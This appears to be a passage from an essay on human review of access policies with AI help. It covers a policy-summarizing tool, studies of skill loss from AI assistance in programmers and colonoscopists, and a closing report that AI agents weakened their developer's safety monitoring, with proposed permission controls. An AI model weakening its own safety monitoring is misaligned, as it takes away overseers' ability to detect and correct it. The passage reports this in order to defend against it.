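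| Task | Correct from the text | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy exposes | 61% | 100% |
| Name one exposed file outside the intended folder | 71% | 85% |
| See that the rewrite added no access | 44% | 95% |
| See that the rewrite removed no access | 39% | 93% |

Everyone used the tool second, on policies they had already seen, so some of the improvement could come from practice. The researchers estimated that practice alone would have produced at most 33 correct answers out of 41 on any of the three tasks with large gains, but they observed 38 to 41.

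The tool uses a language model but checks its output. A fixed procedure first works out the exact set of files that the policy allows. The model rewrites this set as a short pattern, and another fixed procedure measures how closely the pattern matches the original set. If the match is too poor, the tool shows the exact but much longer version. An administrator who wants certainty can require a perfect match, which holds for file names up to a maximum length. The model then affects only how easy the answer is to read.

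A company with such a tool might be tempted to stop reading policies altogether. In aviation, it would have to qualify the tool before doing so.

### What people lose when AI helps

Reviewers need to understand the subject well enough to recognize a mistake, and AI assistance may get in the way of learning it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI assistance impairs learning in a randomized trial at Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a programming library they had never used, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help.

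The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.01). According to Anthropic's summary, the gap was largest on debugging questions, which tested whether people could see that code was wrong and explain why. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The result is somewhat more credible because it is unflattering for Anthropic, which sells AI assistants.

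There are good reasons not to read too much into the trial. InfoQ (2026) quotes the writer Tom Smykowski, who argues that it shows how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. Another writer, Guru Prasad, thinks the important difference is between people who engage with the problem and people who hand it to the AI. The quiz also came right after the task, so the trial can't show whether the gap lasts.

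A study of doctors looked at skills people already had. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four centers in Poland that had introduced an AI system to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

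| Colonoscopies without AI | Procedures | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI system arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |

The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But they did not assign procedures at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have changed for seasonal or other reasons. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skills this way and treats the result as an early signal.

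Neither study tested security staff. The trial is closer to their work, since reviewing a policy is a lot like debugging, and many administrators learn a new policy language on the job. Both studies measured a general loss of skill, which makes a reviewer miss more errors of every kind. They didn't measure whether people pick up an assistant's particular mistakes, which would make a reviewer miss the same errors as the model. An experiment could test this by giving administrators an assistant that consistently leaves out one rule, then asking them to review policies with and without that omission.

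Operators also have to notice changes that nobody asked them to approve. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases of its own agents weakening its safety monitoring. An organization can depend less on operators' attention by denying agents permission to change such controls and having an analyzer check after every change that they still lack it.
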